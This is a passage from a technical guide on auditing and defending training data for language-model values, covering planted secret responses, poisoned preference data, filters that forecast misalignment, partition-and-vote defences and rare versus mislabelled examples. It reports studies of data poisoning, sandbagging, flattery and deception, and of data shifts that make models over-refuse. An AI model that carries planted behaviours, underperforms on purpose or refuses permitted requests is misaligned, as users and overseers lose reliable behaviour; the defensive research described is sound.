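Reading the data may not help either. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) taught models of up to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response using less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The response appeared nowhere in the training text, so a search for it would have found nothing. The method was designed to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, and it requires knowledge of the model's architecture and tokenizer.

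Developers can practise detecting planted data on models that already contain harmless examples of it. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French and English models for this purpose in *Gaperon*, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, along with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. They trained these models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, at least seven times as many as the largest run by Souly and colleagues, which makes them a more realistic test of a detection method. For its own data, a developer should plant several different sets of the same size, run the whole training process on each, and report the worst result along with the average.

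## Spreading influence, and when to leave it concentrated

Developers can control how much one example counts by capping weights or by choosing β for a target effective sample size (ESS). Neither method helps when a source supplies thousands of ordinary examples, or when only three examples teach a value. In those cases developers have to change the data or repeat the training, and both options have drawbacks.

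### Limits on sources and near-duplicates

A developer can cap any one source's or contributor's share of the total weight. In the earlier poisoning example, a contributor with 200 high-scoring examples out of 10,000 still held about 10% of the weight after a cap on each example. Multiplying that contributor's weights by a further 0.18 reduces the share to 2%. But if seven honest experts wrote nearly all the examples on a subject, a tight cap on contributors within that subject removes most of what the model could learn about it.

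Rebalancing sources can also change a model's values even when nobody's opinion has changed. DPO ranks answers by how often they beat the other answers in the data, so the ranking depends on which alternatives appear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example where raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two others.

For example, suppose 51.5% of raters rank a refusal first for a borderline request, then a cautious answer, then a blunt one. The rest rank the cautious answer first, then the blunt one, then the refusal. Refusals and cautious answers are equally common in the data.

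| Share of blunt answers | Refusal's win rate | Cautious answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| 4% | 50.8% | 51.3% |

Every rater prefers the cautious answer to the blunt one, so the cautious answer wins more comparisons when there are more blunt answers. Limiting a source that happens to contain many blunt answers removes some of those wins, and could therefore turn a cautious model into one that refuses.

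Removing near-duplicates stops a contributor from gaining influence by repeating an example, though a determined attacker can paraphrase. It can also remove too much. If a model needs any five of a hundred similar helpline responses to learn to decline, it won't learn to from only one. It is safer to keep several examples from each cluster and limit the cluster's total weight.

### Filtering before training

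Filtering takes the least effort if a developer can spot harmful data before training on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well AI models can do this. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster had to predict whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model.

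Current models did poorly when simply asked, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers' own system scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it. Most of the system's skill comes from judging datasets, and it can predict little about how two models would differ after training on the same data.

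Using the forecasts to choose which examples to drop gave less clear results. Chen and colleagues dropped 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, fine-tuned models on the rest, and compared this with dropping 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned choices.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
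|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Random removal nearly doubled the figure for one model and nearly halved it for another, so ordinary variation may be as large as the benefit of filtering. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering had no clear benefit. It worked better when the researchers planted flattering answers in a tenth of the data, cutting the increase by 26% in one model and 59% in another. But the filter missed most examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

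The gradient filter that Reddy and colleagues applied to Tulu 3 has stronger support, because it beat random removal on all four models. However, the performance of gradient methods also varies between models. When they used gradients to tell insecure code from closely matched secure code, the score was 0.865 for a misaligned Mistral model and only 0.604 for a Qwen one.

### Adding good examples

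Adding good material may work better than removing bad material. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they removed most discussion of AI with a filter that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. They then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO.

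Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned one. In the last column, the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After | After, with assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, good documents added | 9% | 13% | 12% |
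| Filtered, good documents added | 4% | 16% | 11% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training. After post-training, it lowered the rate by 4 points without the assistant prompt and 10 points with it. This benefit mostly disappeared in models also trained on the good documents. The good documents still lowered the rate by more than 20 points after post-training.

Bad documents did not always do lasting harm. Models that saw extra stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 27% of the time after post-training, less often than the unfiltered model. When models saw similar material only near the end of pretraining, the rate was about 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for post-training to target bad behaviour.

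Timing also affects how much good material a developer needs. Adding 500 million tokens of it in a short final stage gave a rate of 15%, close to the 13% from eleven times as much spread over the whole run. A developer can therefore try the short final stage on an existing base model.

The good documents described situations like those in many of the test questions, but before post-training, the misalignment rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Fiction about kind AI characters helped much less. The good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned on narrow bad data, and they lowered average scores on general ability by two to four points. Each model cost about $35,000, so the team trained only one per condition and could not measure variation between runs.

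For preference data, the same advice applies mainly to the preferred responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that their quality affects the result much more than the quality of the rejected ones.

Adding good examples also protects subjects that the data barely cover. If a developer adds 197 good examples to the three on sleeping-pill doses, ten planted examples make up less than 5% of the examples on that subject.

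### Repeating the run

A developer who trains a model only once can't tell whether a value is stable or an accident of that run. Random choices in training, such as the order of the data, depend on a number called the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of four models five times, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning always made the models more harmful, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

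Consistency across seeds was also the test behind Schreiber and Goldstein's count of only two open models misaligned by insecure code.

A developer can test whether a value depends on a few examples by making, say, 20 training runs, each on a different random half of the data. Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't test this, since every run uses the same data.

| What the value depends on | Runs expected to show it |
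|---|---|
| All three of three examples | 2 or 3 |
| Any one of three examples | 17 or 18 |
| Any five of a hundred examples | 20 |

The developer should also repeat one half with several seeds, to measure the variation that doesn't come from the data. If the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds and 5 points across halves, the choice of data contributes a standard deviation of about √(5² − 4²), or 3 points. Twenty half-size runs take as much computing as ten full ones, which is practical for a small fine-tuning set but rarely for pretraining.

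### Partition and vote

Some defences can prove that a small number of planted examples cannot change a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one for image classifiers:

1. Assign each example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every model the same question and return the most common answer.

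An added example lands in one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 51 models vote 40 to 11 to decline a request. In the worst case, each planted example turns one vote from declining to answering. Fourteen planted examples would leave declining ahead 26 to 25, and a fifteenth would reverse the result. In general, a lead of L votes withstands any number of additions smaller than L/2.

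The proof makes no assumption about the content of the planted examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part and the new version may enter another. The guarantee therefore covers seven alterations, not 14. It applies to one question at a time, and it doesn't show that the winning answer is good.

Any fixed rule for assigning examples to parts will do, so a developer could assign them by contributor. All of one person's examples would then go to the same part, and that person could change only one vote, however many examples they wrote. The guarantee would hold against 14 malicious contributors instead of 14 malicious examples, provided one person could not open 15 accounts.

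More parts allow a larger guarantee, but each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 parts, and the typical answer was guaranteed to withstand nine added or deleted examples. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee fell to five, because the weaker models agreed less often. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 parts gave 96% accuracy and a guarantee of 448.

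*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of planted examples any method can withstand is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If that is right, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for further gains.

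For large language models, most of the extra computing comes after fine-tuning. The 51 parts add up to one dataset, so training on them takes about as much computing as a single run. But the developer must then run 51 models to generate each token. Protecting pretraining would be harder still, because each model would train on only a fifty-first of the text.

### Cheaper versions for language models

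In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) reduced the computation needed by sharing one base model and training only a small add-on for each part of the data. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and trained all the add-ons in under two hours on one GPU. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool.

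On a single GPU, response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Training add-ons for only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the guarantee fell to 163 examples. Running enough GPUs in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but cost much more.

Guarantees for free text are weaker, since an early change in wording affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs into 20 parts and trained models with DPO. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and the basic method, changing one pair could not alter the first token in about 95% of answers. For nine changed pairs, the figure was 46%. The guarantee covered an average of about six tokens for one changed pair and half a token for nine.

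Voting worked better against an actual attack than the guarantee suggests. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to insert views or mentions of chosen subjects. For immigration, the attack succeeded 40.5% of the time on a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.9% of the time on the vote of 20 models. That much poison would almost certainly reach all 20 parts of the data, so the guarantee does not cover this attack. The result may not hold against an attacker who plans for the vote.

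A developer could also have models vote on preference labels instead of answers. Small reward models, each trained on one part of the data, would label a fixed and trusted set of response pairs. A single language model would then train on those labels, and users would run only that model. If 51 reward models voted at least 40 to 11 on every pair, 14 planted examples could not change any label, so the same training procedure would produce the same model. But contested questions tend to produce close votes, and one close vote would break the guarantee for the final model.

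An audit doesn't require serving the models to users. An auditor can train the add-ons, ask each one the value questions, and count the votes. The result doesn't certify the released model, but it shows whether add-ons learn the value from most parts of the data or from only a few.

### The case for leaving influence concentrated

Partition-and-vote has a serious drawback for rare values. If only three of 10,000 examples teach a model to withhold sleeping-pill doses, they reach at most three of 51 parts. The models trained on the other parts give out the dose and win the vote. The defence suppresses the three correct examples just as it would suppress three planted ones.

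*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) describes Vitaly Feldman's argument that when data contain many uncommon cases, a model has to memorise some of them to generalise well. An example that is hard to learn may therefore be worth keeping. Uncommon cases probably account for much of what matters in a model's values, since ordinary requests seldom require a choice between helping and refusing.

Capping each example's influence weakens unfamiliar examples the most. Suppose 9,997 familiar examples have gradients of size 0.1 and three unfamiliar ones have gradients of size 5. A cap of 1 leaves the familiar examples unchanged and cuts the influence of the unfamiliar ones to a fifth.

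Research on privacy provides some evidence of this. Differentially private training caps each example's gradient and adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a person's data were in the training set. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reports that such training lowers accuracy most for under-represented and complex groups, in image and language tasks. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adds that capping may protect against outliers, but that examples from minority groups are not outliers. It proposes adjusting the cap for each group.

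The noise may cause part of the damage. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that a smaller cap delayed the harm that noise did to minority groups. None of these experiments measured a language model's values, so they show that a cap can erase rare cases but not how often this would happen to a model's values.

Giving rare examples extra weight doesn't reliably help either. In *FOSSIL*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small simulated classification task with nine common cases for every rare one. Simple reweighting lowered the share of rare cases detected from 63% to 55%, while a more elaborate scheme that also accounted for difficulty raised it to 70%.

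High influence doesn't prove that an example is valuable. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 5,000 preference pairs by their influence on a validation set, then continued DPO separately on each third. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement on new pairs, while the least influential third made the models worse. The most influential third helped at first but then caused overfitting to a narrow group of pairs. Rankings differed between models, and a pair that helped one could harm another. The experiments used small models and general-purpose preferences, so the most influential third may have contained few of the rare cases that matter for values. Still, the results are a reason to inspect influential examples before protecting them.

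### Telling a rare example from a wrong one

Suppose two preference pairs each have a DPO weight of 0.98. In one, a user mentions an unusual drug interaction, and the preferred response correctly advises calling an ambulance. In the other, a labeller clicked the wrong button. Both weights are high because both pairs contradict what the model has learned.

Counting how often a model forgets an example doesn't separate mislabelled examples from unusual ones. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found both kinds among the images that models forgot most often.

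Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a better test for telling mislabelled examples from rare ones. They split a dataset in half, trained a classifier on one half until it got every example right, then continued training on the other half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded when the classifier started getting it wrong and never recovered. The classifier forgot mislabelled examples quickly, because similar examples in the new data contradicted their labels, but it forgot rare examples slowly, because little in the new data resembled them.

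On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, this measure identified the mislabeled examples with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from ordinary training. Removing the examples a classifier learned last reduced its accuracy, while removing those it forgot first could improve accuracy.

The test is less reliable for values. Maini and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random, but labellers who share a bias make the same mistake in both halves, so further training would reinforce it. The model will also probably forget a minority opinion as fast as an error if most of the second half contradicts it. People therefore have to look at the examples too.

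| Evidence | Rare and correct | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight during training | High | High |
| Further training on other data | Model forgets it slowly | Model forgets it quickly |
| Fresh labels from informed reviewers | They confirm the label | They reverse it |
| Retraining without it | Worse answers to similar prompts | Similar or better answers |

The reviewers should know the subject and should not see the original label. If they disagree, the example is neither rare nor wrong as the table uses those terms, and the developer has to decide which answer the model should give. For the retraining test, the developer needs new prompts on the same subject with answers that experts have checked.

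### From findings to actions

The right remedy depends on whether the influential examples are correct, so most findings call for one more check before the developer changes anything.

| Audit finding | What to check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples hold most of the weight | Do reviewers confirm them? | If so, add similar examples before lowering their weight. If not, correct them. If the scores are mostly noise, raise β or cap the weights. |
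| Removing a few examples changes a value | Does the change hold across seeds? | Write more examples if they are correct. Otherwise remove them or swap their labels, as researchers did for OLMo 2. |
| One source drives a behaviour | Does removing other sources of equal size have less effect? | Limit its weight, then test contested topics for reversed preferences. |
| A few labels could reverse a preference | Did the labellers make mistakes or disagree? | Relabel mistakes or use a robust preference loss. Settle disagreements by an explicit policy. |
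| A small planted set can change a behaviour | Who could add such examples? | Limit contributors and add examples of the right behaviour. Consider voting for narrow, high-stakes decisions. |
| The value varies between seeds | Is the variation large enough to matter? | Add examples, and test the exact model that will be released. |
| No examples in this stage explain the behaviour | Did it come from pretraining or a teacher model? | Add good examples late in pretraining, or change the teacher. |

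When the diagnosis is uncertain, adding checked examples is usually the safest choice. Deleting data can remove safety training by mistake, as Reddy and colleagues' filter did.

The developer would ask a pharmacist to confirm the answers in the three sleeping-pill examples, and would leave the examples' weights unchanged. The developer would then write a few hundred more examples covering other drugs, phrasings and languages, along with harmless questions about medicines that the model should still answer. If nearly all models trained on random halves of the new data withhold the doses and still answer the harmless questions, the value no longer depends on those three examples.
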